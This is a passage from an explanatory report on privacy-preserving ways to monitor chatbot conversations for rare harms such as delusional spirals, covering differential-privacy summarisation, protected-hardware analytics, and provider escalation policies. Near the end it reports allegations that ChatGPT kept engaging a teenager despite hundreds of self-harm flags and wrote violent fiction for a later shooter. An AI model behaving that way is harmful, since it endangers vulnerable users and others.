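The keyword list could reveal private information if it contained a word that only one person had used, so Liu and colleagues built most of their lists under DP. In one version, a standard formula called TF-IDF gives high scores to words that are frequent in a conversation and rare elsewhere. In another, a language model suggests three to five keywords for each conversation. Both versions keep only the words that pass a noisy threshold, and a language model then cuts the list to about 200.

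Rare words are unlikely to survive this process. Under the paper's formula, about 66 conversations must contribute a word for it to have an even chance of passing the threshold, assuming an ε of 1, a δ of one in a million and up to five words per conversation. The prompt for the final selection then includes an instruction to favor the most common words if the model has to choose.

A provider can also make the list from public data, which uses none of the privacy budget. The researchers did this with WildChat, and also tried a hybrid that adds words from the private conversations to fill gaps in the public list. A public list can omit terms that became common after it was made.

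### What the tests found

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of about a million chatbot conversations, using Gemini 2.0 Flash. They compared it with a simplified version of Clio that had no formal privacy protection, treating that version's summaries as the correct answer. They measured *topic coverage*, the share of topics in those summaries that also appeared in Urania's. They also showed a language model individual conversations with the summaries from both systems and asked which summary was better.

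The totals in the table include an ε of 1 for the group sizes and another 1 for making the keyword list.

| Privacy setting | ε for centers / keyword counts | Total ε | Topic coverage | Judge preferred Urania |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 10 / 5 | 17 | 72% | 62% |
| Weak | 8 / 4 | 14 | 46% | 65% |
| Medium | 4 / 2 | 8 | 27% | 69% |
| Strongest | 2 / 1 | 5 | 8% | 64% |

Without noise, coverage was 91%. Even the most private setting has a total ε of 5, so none meets NIST's standard for strong protection.

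The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to 300 at the strongest. The researchers attribute this mainly to the private version of k-means, which finds fewer usable centers as the noise increases and places some centers where there are no conversations. Between the two weakest settings, the number of groups fell by only 11%, but coverage fell by 36%. The researchers suspect that the method systematically drops certain kinds of conversation, but they couldn't tell from their tests which kinds.

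Coverage also depended on the keyword list. With the privacy settings for centers and counts held at 8 and 4, it was 46% with the TF-IDF list, 51% with the public list and 59% with the list a language model suggested.

### Why the judge missed the loss

The loss of most topics did not stop the judge from preferring Urania's summaries, because the judge saw one conversation at a time, with the summary each system had assigned to it, and never saw a list of the missing topics. If severe reality distortion potential appears in 0.076% of conversations, as in Sharma's study, a random sample of 1,000 comparisons would contain fewer than one such conversation on average. Urania could fail on all such conversations without noticeably changing the score.

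The preference is also weak evidence that the summaries of ordinary conversations are good. When a model scored each summary on its own, from 1 to 5, both systems averaged below 1.4. In one example, a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian. The simplified Clio labeled the group "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania labeled it "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", probably because "Russian" was not on the list. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a model may mistake such breadth for thoroughness and recommend human evaluation.

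Summaries are especially likely to leave out rare harms. Suppose 760 of a million conversations have severe reality distortion potential. If Urania sorts the million into 300 groups, the average group has more than 3,300 conversations. Even if all 760 were in one group of that size, they would make up less than a quarter of it, and the group's most common keywords would probably come from the other conversations.

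Putting them in a small group of their own would not solve the problem. At the strongest privacy setting, the noise added to each keyword count has a scale of 5. With 200 keywords, about one irrelevant keyword per group will gain 23 or more false mentions. If 20 people shared the porch-light belief and the model picked "surveillance" for all of them, that keyword could still rank below an irrelevant one such as "recipes".

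This noise does not grow with the amount of data. If the belief were equally common, a provider with a hundred times as many conversations would have about 2,000 people in the porch-light group, and the same noise would hardly matter. A large provider can therefore describe much rarer themes than these tests suggest, as long as it makes enough groups.

### How Urania withstood an attack

Liu and colleagues ran a small privacy test at an ε of 21, trying to tell from the summaries whether a set of 100 invented conversations included a particular one about health. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attack scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio. Knop and Liu call this evidence of significantly stronger protection. But with 200 runs, half of them including the health conversation, each score has a margin of error of about 0.08, so the difference could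 easily be due to chance.

Annamalai and colleagues provide better evidence. They tested Urania against the five-symptom version of the Cliopatra attack, in which guessing alone succeeds 50% of the time.

| Models used | Urania, ε = 25 | Urania, ε = 50 | Copy of Clio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 47% | 53% | 63% |
| Llama 3 | 46% | 53% | 60% |
| Gemma 3 | 44% | 56% | 71% |
| Qwen 3 | 48% | 83% | 93% |

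At an ε of 25, the attacker would have done slightly better by ignoring the summaries, because the noise sometimes put an unrelated disease in the description and misled the attacker. At an ε of 50, the attack worked very well with Qwen models but beat guessing by only three to six percentage points with the other models.

A calculation shows why doubling ε can matter so much. Suppose a third of the total ε goes to the keyword counts and the keyword list has 200 words. The attacker knows what the fake conversations contain, so the patient's illness appears as one extra mention. At an ε of 25, noise also gives about 32 other keywords at least one extra mention, which makes the illness hard to pick out. At an ε of 50, only about seven others get one, so the illness is easier to pick out.

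Neither value offers a meaningful formal guarantee. Annamalai and colleagues chose such large values for comparison with Clio's privacy grader and say that real systems typically don't use them. The result at 25 is evidence that this attack fails. The researchers designed it for Clio, so an attack designed for Urania might do better.

### One conversation, one batch

Urania's guarantee covers a single conversation, so even at the strongest setting tested, a spiral of 21 conversations would have a total ε of 105. A provider could make the guarantee cover each user by including only one random conversation per person. That would be easy to implement, but the analysis would include only one evening of a three-week spiral.

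Liu and colleagues also designed Urania for a fixed batch of conversations and describe continuous updating as an open problem. If a provider runs Urania again each month, k-means will choose new centers, so an analyst may not be able to tell whether a theme has grown or the groups have changed. Reusing the old centers would keep the groups comparable but would force new kinds of conversation into old groups. The provider would also have to keep updating the keyword list, since people often describe new harms in new words.

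Google has since used Urania on real conversations. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image tools*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people created or edited pictures. They report a total ε of at most 0.04 per conversation, with a δ of zero, and still describe roughly 800 groups. Even for a person with 21 conversations, the total ε would be at most 0.84.

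Random sampling helps to explain how such a low ε can be compatible with useful results. If each conversation has a probability *q* of entering the sample, and nobody outside knows which ones did, then a δ-free analysis with a given ε has a smaller one for the full set of conversations:

ε after sampling = ln(1 + q × (e^ε − 1))

If *q* is 1%, for example, sampling reduces an ε of 1.6 to about 0.039. Tucker-Ray and colleagues don't give their sampling rate, but they say the sample was a small fraction of total use. Sampling suits a company with billions of conversations better than a small mental health app, which may need all of its data to find any rare cases.

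The study also asked 21 yes-or-no questions about each conversation, such as whether the user wanted to change the lighting. The rarest feature in its country rankings, meme formats, appeared in 0.4% to 0.7% of conversations, at least five times the rate of severe reality distortion potential in Sharma's study. The study detected no humor or meme formats in the marketing category.

No one checked the labels against the conversations, because Google restricted access to users' images and conversations. The researchers treat their results as a rough guide. They attribute the lack of checking to Urania's privacy techniques, but applying differential privacy to the published output does not stop a company from having staff check a sample internally. Unchecked labels matter little in a study of image editing but would be a serious weakness in a study of rare harms.

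### A fixed list of clinical signs

A provider that mainly cares about psychological harm could replace the 200 general keywords with a list of clinical signs. Clinicians could write the list from published research and donated logs, so writing it would use none of the privacy budget. It might include "believes the chatbot is sentient", "feels watched", "has a special mission", "is barely sleeping" and "has stopped taking medication".

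The provider could then skip the grouping and count each sign across all conversations. If a conversation can have up to five signs and ε is 1, the noise in each count is about ±15. In a sample of 1.5 million, a sign that appears in one conversation in 10,000 would have a count of 150, give or take 10%. The provider could also count pairs of signs, to learn how often people who believe the chatbot is sentient are also barely sleeping. Five signs make ten pairs, so with another ε of 1 the noise in each pair's count would be ±30.

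This would be a good way to track known harms, but it could not reveal new ones, and finding new harms is the main reason for writing summaries. The limit of five signs would also omit some of the signs in the most severe conversations, which might show eight. Each sign works like a classifier, and its false alarms could easily cause more error than the noise added for privacy.

A provider can keep some ability to discover new patterns by first selecting relevant conversations, as Sharma's team did, and summarizing only those. This doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee if the classifier judges each conversation separately. With recipes and code removed, the porch-light conversations would make up a larger share of the data. But the summaries would leave out any relevant conversations the classifier missed, and private k-means may find few good centers among only 7,200 conversations.

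### Topics without embeddings

Newer methods do not use private k-means. *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026), which shares most of Urania's authors, first collects keywords from all conversations and keeps those that pass a noisy threshold. A language model proposes topics from these keywords, and another step assigns each conversation to a topic. The software then repeats the process within each topic to find narrower ones.

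With a small ε, fewer keywords survive and the topics become broader but remain coherent. If no keywords survive, the model proposes topics from general knowledge. It might suggest "fear of surveillance" even when nobody has mentioned it, so readers need the noisy size of each topic to know whether it is real.

Cohen and colleagues compared the two systems on six datasets with ε values from 0.1 to 10. A language model was better at matching conversations to the correct group description with CALLIOPE's descriptions than with Urania's. The two systems grouped similar conversations about equally well. CALLIOPE costs more to run, at about $175 on the largest dataset compared with $40 for Urania. The datasets consist of items such as bank customers' questions, tweets and film reviews, so the results may not carry over to long conversations with a chatbot.

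Some of these datasets had only 13,000 to 23,000 items, not many more than the 7,200 conversations in Sharma's reality distortion analysis. CALLIOPE may therefore suit studies of preselected harmful conversations better than Urania. It would still miss small themes. If half of an ε of 1 were used to choose keywords and each conversation supplied five keywords, a keyword would have to appear in well over 100 of the 7,200 conversations to pass the threshold. Like Urania, CALLIOPE protects single conversations and works on fixed batches.

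### Artificial records and conversations

A provider can also publish artificial data that resemble the real data, as the Census Bureau did in 2020. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) generates an artificial table. Analysts write the questions they want to answer, and a language model turns them into columns, such as what the user believed and how the chatbot responded. The software finds categories for each column under DP, and a model proposes others that may have been missed because the data were sparse. The software then measures the relationships between columns, with noise added, and generates artificial rows that match them.

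The researchers gave a language model only the output of each system and asked it factual questions about WildChat. At an ε of 1, the model answered 63% correctly using SHIP's table and 6% using Urania's summaries. The comparison favors SHIP because its table was prepared with these kinds of question in mind. SHIP's score fell to 53% at an ε of 5, which suggests privacy noise was not the main source of error.

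SHIP did poorly on sequences. When Chen and colleagues asked which subjects came up in each conversation and in what order, the table contained too many short sequences and missed the long ones, even at an ε of 10. Each complete sequence counts as its own category, and most long sequences are too rare to pass the threshold. This seriously limits the study of delusional spirals, because a path from career advice to romance to planning a wedding with the chatbot may be unique even if each stage is common.

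Artificial conversations would preserve more detail than a table. A provider can produce them by training a language model on real conversations while limiting how much each conversation can change the model and adding noise to every update. Anything the model writes is post-processing, so outside researchers could read thousands of its conversations and test new classifiers on them without using more of the privacy budget. Apple's method of polling devices about artificial messages is another way to make such text more like what people really write.

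For rare harms, though, artificial conversations can mislead. Noise is added during training to keep the model from learning what only a few people wrote. But the model was also trained on books and web pages about delusions, so it could write a convincing conversation about porch-light signals even if no user had ever had one. A researcher who found that conversation would have to go back to the private data to tell whether it reflected a real pattern. Artificial conversations are more useful for finding common causes of false alarms, such as fiction and role-play, because enough people write those for the model to learn them despite the noise.

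## Processing conversations where no employee can read them

Differential privacy limits what a published count or summary reveals, but an engineer with access to the underlying logs can still read them. In October 2025, Google described an analysis system meant to prevent even its own staff from reading users' data. Users' phones encrypt the data before sending it, and only approved programs running in protected hardware can decrypt it. Cheu and colleagues designed the system assuming that the company operating it might try to look at individual records or interfere with the processing.

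### From a phone to a noisy total

Whoever runs an ordinary server can copy its memory, including any text that a program is working on. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that prevents this by keeping its memory encrypted. The program inside can read the data, but the machine's operator can't. Google's system works in five steps:

1. The phone encrypts the data and attaches an *access policy*, which lists the programs that may process the data and the privacy settings they must use, including ε and δ.
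2. A key service, which itself runs in a TEE, gives the decryption key only to programs on that list, and only if they are running in TEEs.
3. A language model reads one upload and answers a question about it, such as what the topic is. The software then resets the model so that nothing carries over to the next upload.
4. Another program limits how much each upload can contribute, adds up the answers and adds noise.
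5. The key service records that the uploads have been used, then lets Google's analysts open the noisy total.

The record in the last step prevents Google from running the same count repeatedly and averaging the results to remove the noise. Google can't erase the record by restarting the key service, because that would also destroy the keys to the uploads.

Even with encryption, the operator can choose which uploads to process together, or add fake ones, as the Cliopatra attacker did. Cheu and colleagues give an example involving a setting that the software automatically adjusts to the 83rd percentile of the number of categories per upload. If an attacker mixes Alice's upload with 82 fakes that have one category and 17 that have two, the 83rd-lowest value is Alice's own, which reveals whether her upload has a second, embarrassing category. Google therefore adds noise when it calculates this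 setting, as well as to the final total.

### What an outsider can check

A phone needs evidence that the key service is running the code Google has promised to run. The processor provides this through *attestation*, in which it computes a fingerprint of the software in the TEE and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. The phone checks the key service's fingerprint before uploading anything, and the key service checks those of the other programs.

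A fingerprint is useful only if people know what the code does. Google publishes the source code, so anyone can compile it and confirm that the result has the same fingerprint. Phones also upload data only if the key service's software and the access policy appear in Rekor, a public log designed to reveal tampering. Google therefore can't show auditors one version and secretly give a particular user's phone a different one.

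With these tools, an outsider can verify which programs can decrypt the uploads, how many times they can use each upload, and what ε and δ apply to the results. Researchers had to reverse-engineer Apple's software to learn as much about its telemetry. But somebody still has to read the code and watch the log that Google publishes.

The access policy doesn't specify the question that the language model answers. Google can leave this out because the noise protects individuals whatever the question is. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) explains that developers can change the question often, and that even one designed to single out a user would not reveal that person's data. This argument is sound for individuals, but a user who accepts Google counting recordings of business meetings might object to it counting people who sound depressed, and the policy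 would allow both.

Outsiders also can't verify that Google deletes uploads on time. The keys expire, but the key service gets the time from Google's servers. Google has some incentive to keep the clock accurate, because phones stop uploading if it is far off in either direction.

### Topics in the Recorder app

Google first used the language-model version of this system in Recorder, an app that records and transcribes speech on its Pixel phones. The system analyzes some transcripts from people who have turned on a setting called "Improve for everyone". Gemma 3 4B, an openly available model with about 4 billion parameters, sorts the transcripts into topics, and Google receives only the noisy totals. Lagzdin and Ramage suggest that a model in the TEE could also grade Recorder's summaries, so developers could find errors without reading anyone's transcripts.

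They report an ε of 1 for a chart of Recorder topics and call the guarantee "user-level", but according to Cheu and colleagues, the system treats each upload as a separate privacy unit. The two descriptions agree only if each person contributes a single upload to the chart. Google plans to put an identifier inside the encrypted part of each upload so that software in the TEE can group a person's uploads without showing the identifier to anyone.

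The small model is a bigger obstacle to counting psychological harm than the noise is, because when a harm is rare, even a few false alarms per thousand users would distort the count far more.

Google is adapting the system to run models with more than 20 billion parameters on graphics processors that have their own protected mode. A larger model would probably make fewer mistakes, but the provider would still have to measure its error rate. Staff can't open the uploads to check the labels, so they would have to test the model on donated or synthetic conversations, which are poor substitutes for ordinary traffic.

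### Adding up answers without seeing them

Protected hardware is not perfectly secure. In *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, Gascón and Raykova (2026) write that researchers regularly find new ways to get information out of TEEs, and they expect them to find more. Their design, which Google announced in May 2026, adds secure aggregation, so breaking into the TEE would not by itself expose anyone's answer.

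For example, suppose three phones have the answers 1, 0 and 1. Each adds a secret random number (52, 17 and 88) to its answer and sends the result to the server. The server receives 53, 17 and 89, which add up to 159. If it then receives the total of the secret numbers, 157, it can subtract that to find that the answers add up to 2, but it can't determine which phones answered 1. Google's protocol uses a form of encryption that similarly lets the server add up the encrypted answers and the keys without seeing any of them separately.

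Small committees of phones hold the information needed to decrypt the total, and no phone can decrypt anything alone. The server receives the total with noise already added. The scheme fails if an attacker controls enough phones on a committee, which is one reason to keep the TEE as a second layer.

Earlier versions required phones to stay online for several rounds of messages. *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024) showed how each contributing phone could send one message without waiting for the others. *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) explains that the committee in Willow also has to check that the server added up the messages correctly. Otherwise, a dishonest server could present one phone's message as the total.

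Google plans to use the new design for SafetyCore, an Android service that supports safety features such as protection from unwanted content. Developers want to know which threats the phone's classifiers catch and where the classifiers need to improve. The content will stay on the phone, and Google will receive only aggregate data on how well the tools work.

Gascón and Raykova say this will let engineers measure the classifiers' "true positive" rate, but they don't explain how a phone could check whether a label was right. It could record that a user dismissed a warning, for example, but that wouldn't show the label was wrong, because people dismiss correct warnings too, and someone in a delusional spiral would be especially likely to.

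With the extra protection, the server never receives the text, so it can add up numbers but can't run a language model on the conversations. The phone has to classify them instead. Cheu and colleagues put the language model on the server partly because models that fit on a phone are less capable and can slow the phone down.

For delusional spirals, though, classifying on the phone has one clear advantage, because the phone could label a month of conversations, apply a rule such as requiring three positive labels, and send a single yes or no. The provider could then count people instead of conversations without a central record linking each person's conversations. The privacy guarantee would cover everything each person wrote that month.

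### Side channels and the chip maker

Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't yet protect against *side channels*, which are indirect clues such as the length of an encrypted upload, the time a program takes or its pattern of memory use. A very long upload probably contains a long conversation. If the software did extra work whenever the model detected a crisis, the operator might identify those uploads from the timing alone. Adding noise to the final total doesn't hide these clues.

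They also assume that the company running the system is independent of the chip's manufacturer and does not collude with it. The phone accepts a fingerprint because the manufacturer certifies the key that signed it, so a dishonest manufacturer could certify a fake TEE. For Recorder, Google uses processors made by AMD, a separate company.

That separation may become harder to maintain, because Lagzdin and Ramage hope to run larger analyses on TPUs, chips that Google designs itself. If users had to rely on those chips for proof that Google could not read their data, Google would be vouching for its own honesty. It would then need another safeguard, such as outside inspection of the chips or secure aggregation.

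### What a chatbot provider would have to change

Recorder's transcripts are created on the phone, so Google can encrypt them before they reach its servers. Most chatbots, however, run on the provider's servers, which receive conversations in readable form to answer them. If OpenAI sent copies of its logs through a system like Google's, staff with access to the original logs could still read the conversations, even if the monitoring software were perfectly private.

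Even so, the monitoring system would never produce a readable list of accounts labeled "possible psychosis", so there would be no existing list for an intruder to steal or a court to demand. The provider could also keep encrypted labels after deleting the conversations, and let only one program use them, only to count people whose warning signs had become more frequent. That would avoid some of the danger of linking conversations over many months. But as long as the readable logs existed, the provider could run the same classifier on them outside the TEE and make the list.

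To rule this out, a provider would have to run the chatbot itself in a TEE. The user's device would encrypt each message, and only the approved model could decrypt it. Apple and Meta already run some AI features on servers this way, though Cheu and colleagues note that such systems differ in how much outsiders can inspect and how much users must trust the operator.

The provider would also have to protect every other copy of the text. Chat history, search, memory, abuse detection and customer support all use past conversations, and each would need its own program on the access policy. A long list of programs would be harder for outsiders to check, and one badly designed program could undo the protection. For example, if a support tool let an employee open any conversation, attesting the other programs would be almost pointless.

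Running the chatbot itself in TEEs would also be far more demanding than running only the monitoring there. A provider can monitor by analyzing a sample of conversations overnight with a modest model, but its chatbot has to answer hundreds of millions of people immediately with its best model. Staff could also no longer read a conversation when something went wrong, unless the user chose to share it.

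### When access depends on company rules

OpenAI's usage study relied mainly on internal rules and automated processing to protect users' privacy. The September 2025 version of *How People Use ChatGPT* sampled about 1.1 million conversations and took one message from each. An internal tool called Privacy Filter removed identifying details, and language models then assigned each message to fixed categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context. The researchers saw only the categories. They tested the classifiers on public WildChat conversations so that they didn't have to read private ones.

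The study also describes "frictions" that prevent accidental access, such as screens that don't display message text. These probably stop most casual reading, but they are much weaker than encryption. OpenAI still holds the text and can change its own screens and rules, so users have to trust the company that nobody read their messages.

The researchers protected data on users' jobs and education more strictly. An outside vendor held these data in a *data clean room*, a system that lets two organizations run agreed calculations on their combined data without seeing each other's records. Six co-authors and the data partner had to approve each query, and the partner refused to release figures for groups of fewer than 100 users. If the sample included 99 anesthesiologists, the results would either omit them or count them among medical professionals. A minimum group size has the weaknesses that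 Cliopatra exploited, but a second organization could at least refuse a request.

Anthropic has moved some of this control to its business customers. With its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer's own cloud account stores the data used to detect misuse, and the customer does any human review by default, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. The customer also controls the encryption keys and the records of who has opened the data, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. The Stack reports that Anthropic's software can still monitor the data.

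This may suit a bank that doesn't want Anthropic's staff to read its documents. But it would be a bad way to monitor distress, because the employer would receive the alert, and an employee may be more afraid of the employer than of Anthropic. A person using a chatbot at home has no separate organization to hold the keys.

| Arrangement | Who holds the stored data | What restricts the provider's staff |
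|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's usage study | OpenAI | Company rules and screens that hide the text |
| Anthropic's enterprise safeguards | The customer | The customer's keys and access rules |
| Google's Recorder system | Google, in encrypted form | Keys that only approved programs can obtain |
| Google's system with secure aggregation | The user's phone | The text never leaves the phone |

### The disputes of September 2026

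Two disputes about scientific credit show how hard it is for a company to prove that it did not use a customer's conversations. On September 8, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on closely related research with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. They had used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and Buckmaster asked whether their private material had played a role in the solution (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*).

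OpenAI said it had not accessed the two mathematicians' user data while working on the proof, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the approaches appeared to be different. The company also said it was unlikely that "de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. OpenAI says it doesn't train on business customers' data by default, and that people with personal ChatGPT accounts can opt out of training on their conversations. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that no evidence proves the model was trained on the mathematicians' private work.

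Later that month, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre had studied the same system in Copenhagen for four years. He told The New York Times that his team had often used Claude in this work, and he suspected that Anthropic's discovery had drawn on that work, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog, yapay zekayı eğittiğinden* (2026).

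Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team could not access them (*Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, New York Times story in The Irish Times, 2026). Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested (Hunt, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026).

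Both denials may be true, and researchers often reach the same result independently. But only the companies have the evidence of who opened the transcripts and which programs processed them. If the transcripts had existed only in encrypted form, under a published access policy that didn't allow training or searches by staff, outsiders could have checked much of this. They still couldn't have learned where the idea came from, since a researcher might have heard about it from a colleague.

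OpenAI's remark about de-identified data also applies to conversations about mental health. Removing a mathematician's name from an unpublished proof doesn't remove the idea, which may be the part they most want to keep private. Similarly, someone who has told a chatbot about an unusual delusion may not want staff to read the conversation, even if the staff don't know who wrote it.

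## When monitoring leads to action on one user

A provider can count people in crisis without knowing who they are, but it can't help any of them that way. Differential privacy can't cover a useful warning, because the warning has to depend on one user's conversation, so a provider that wants both to count people and to help them needs two systems. The system for helping people needs its own rules for what triggers an action, who may read the conversation and how long the record is kept. The provider also has to keep the two systems separate, because users would have good reason to distrust a count that staff could turn back into a list of names.

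Anthropic uses one tool, Clio, for both purposes, and staff can trace its results to an account only in safety work. Users have to trust the company to keep the two uses separate. Anthropic doesn't explain in its description of Clio what staff may do once they have found an account.

### From a changed reply to a police visit

The mildest action a provider can take is to change the chatbot's reply. The model already processes the conversation to respond to it, so nobody else has to read it, and the provider doesn't have to store a label after the conversation ends. If the model mistakes a novelist for someone in distress, the reply will include an unnecessary expression of concern.

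Routing a conversation to a different model goes slightly further. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* reported that in September 2025 OpenAI was starting to send some conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which the company said apply safety guidelines more consistently. The router has to label the conversation, but it can discard the label once it has picked a model. The software needs only the user's country to show a suitable crisis line, and the user decides whether to call. All three measures could run inside protected hardware like Google's, where no employee could see which conversations had triggered them.

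| Action | Needs a stored label? | Needs a human reader? | Who else learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed reply | No | No | Nobody |
| Routing to a safer model | No | No | Nobody |
| Crisis line | No | No | Nobody, unless the user calls |
| Ending the conversation | No | No | Nobody |
| Pausing an account after several such conversations | Yes | No | Possibly the provider's staff |
| Notice to a parent or chosen contact | Yes | Yes, under OpenAI's rules | Reviewers and the contact |
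| Human review | Yes, at least until the review | Yes | Reviewers |
| Referral to police or emergency services | Yes | Yes, under OpenAI's rules | Reviewers, police and perhaps a court |

The two middle rows come from changes that OpenAI announced in October 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end conversations in which someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such conversations. Pausing an account on this basis requires a record of the earlier conversations, which ending a single conversation does not.

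The dig.watch article *OpenAI introduces a trusted contact safety feature in ChatGPT* describes how an adult user can name someone to be notified about a possible serious risk of self-harm. That person has a week to accept. If ChatGPT later detects such a risk, it tells the user that the contact may be notified and encourages the user to get in touch first. A small team then reviews the situation and aims to finish in under an hour. If notified, the contact learns only that self-harm came up in a worrying way and receives no transcript. OpenAI concedes in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* that a notice "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing".

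The great advantage of this arrangement is that people can consent to it while they are well. But it reaches only those who sign up, and people who have already withdrawn from friends and family may be the least likely to do so.

OpenAI could remove the human reviewer and let software send the notices. No one at the company would then see the conversation, but every false alarm would reach someone close to the user, such as a parent or best friend. Human review prevents some mistaken notices but reduces privacy, sometimes by a lot. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), reviewers of a flagged conversation also consider the surrounding text and relevant patterns of behavior over time, so one flagged sentence can expose months of a user's activity to a reviewer.

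Reviewers also have limited time. At five minutes each, reviewing the 1.2 million weekly users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent would take 100,000 hours a week, the full-time work of 2,500 people. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes "a tiny group" that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages. A team that size has to rely on software to choose what it reads, so a person may never see a case that the software ranks low.

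### OpenAI's rules for self-harm and for threats

OpenAI treats danger to the user and danger to others differently. According to Axios, the company said in September 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy. Its April 2026 policy mentions police only for harm to others. For self-harm, it lists crisis resources, encouragement to seek help and, in rare cases, a notice to the parents of a teenager with a linked account. Parents receive only the information they need to keep the teenager safe.

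Automated systems flag conversations that may involve threats to others, and trained staff review them. The reviewers can dismiss a case, ban the user or pass the case on for a more detailed investigation. OpenAI notifies police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not named a target, a weapon and a time. Mental health and behavioral experts help with hard cases. Users can appeal a ban.

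Neither set of rules covers a delusional spiral unless it also involves self-harm or violence. Under these policies, Allan Brooks would probably have received only a better reply or a safer model, even when he believed most strongly in his mathematics. That may be the right limit, because he wasn't threatening anyone and calling his relatives about his ideas on encryption would have been a serious intrusion.

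OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). That is about 15 a week, or one for every 60 million weekly users. OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown either. To judge whether 200 is too many or too few, outsiders would need to know how many accounts reviewers examined, how many referrals led police to a real danger, and how many police visits did harm.

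### The flags in the Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. The *First Amended Complaint* that Edelson PC wrote for his parents alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. According to the complaint, the flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. It also alleges that OpenAI never stopped any of his conversations, although the company could stop conversations that requested copyrighted text.

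If these numbers are right, the classifier produced plenty of evidence, but some obvious rules for using it would not have worked. According to the complaint, Adam's use of ChatGPT also grew, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. Flags and total use would then have risen by similar factors, so the share of his messages that were flagged may hardly have changed. A weekly count of flags would have shown the escalation much more clearly. It would also have picked up some people who write about suicide for other reasons, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many.

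Individual scores could also be badly wrong. The complaint alleges that Adam's last image, which showed preparations for his suicide, scored 0% for self-harm risk, even though ChatGPT's written reply correctly interpreted the image. A provider relying on that score alone would have missed the most urgent moment in the record.

All of this is the family's account. The scores come from OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier also available to outside developers, and a high score doesn't prove that any employee saw an alert. OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and had not caused his death, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It also said he had told ChatGPT that he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts years before he used it. The courts have not decided who is responsible. KQED's *Families Suing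 OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* reported on December 1, 2026, that families were still pursuing their claims in court.

If ChatGPT told the user to seek help 100 times, as OpenAI says in its defense, then it detected signs of danger at least some of the time. The dispute is more about whether repeating that advice was enough when it evidently wasn't working. A provider could treat repeated crisis messages as a reason to try something else, but only if it kept a record of them.

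### The account OpenAI banned before Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then died by suicide. Police said about 25 others were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

The main facts about the earlier warning come from OpenAI. Its vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the shooter's account and sent it to human reviewers. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but did not tell the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". After police released the shooter's name, OpenAI discovered a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

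British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September. The province alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarizes The Guardian. This allegation is based on whistleblowers who spoke to The Wall Street Journal. ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026) relays the Journal's account that employees discussed a referral and that the company decided the conversations did not meet its threshold.

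Outsiders have had little chance to check that decision. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, reports that the province's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to give the government the chats. A 90-page lawsuit describes some of the conversations, and Global News' *ChatGPT allegedly wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter* reports an allegation that ChatGPT wrote violent fiction for the shooter. If that was what the reviewers saw, they faced the same difficulty as a classifier in distinguishing a novelist from someone who intends violence.

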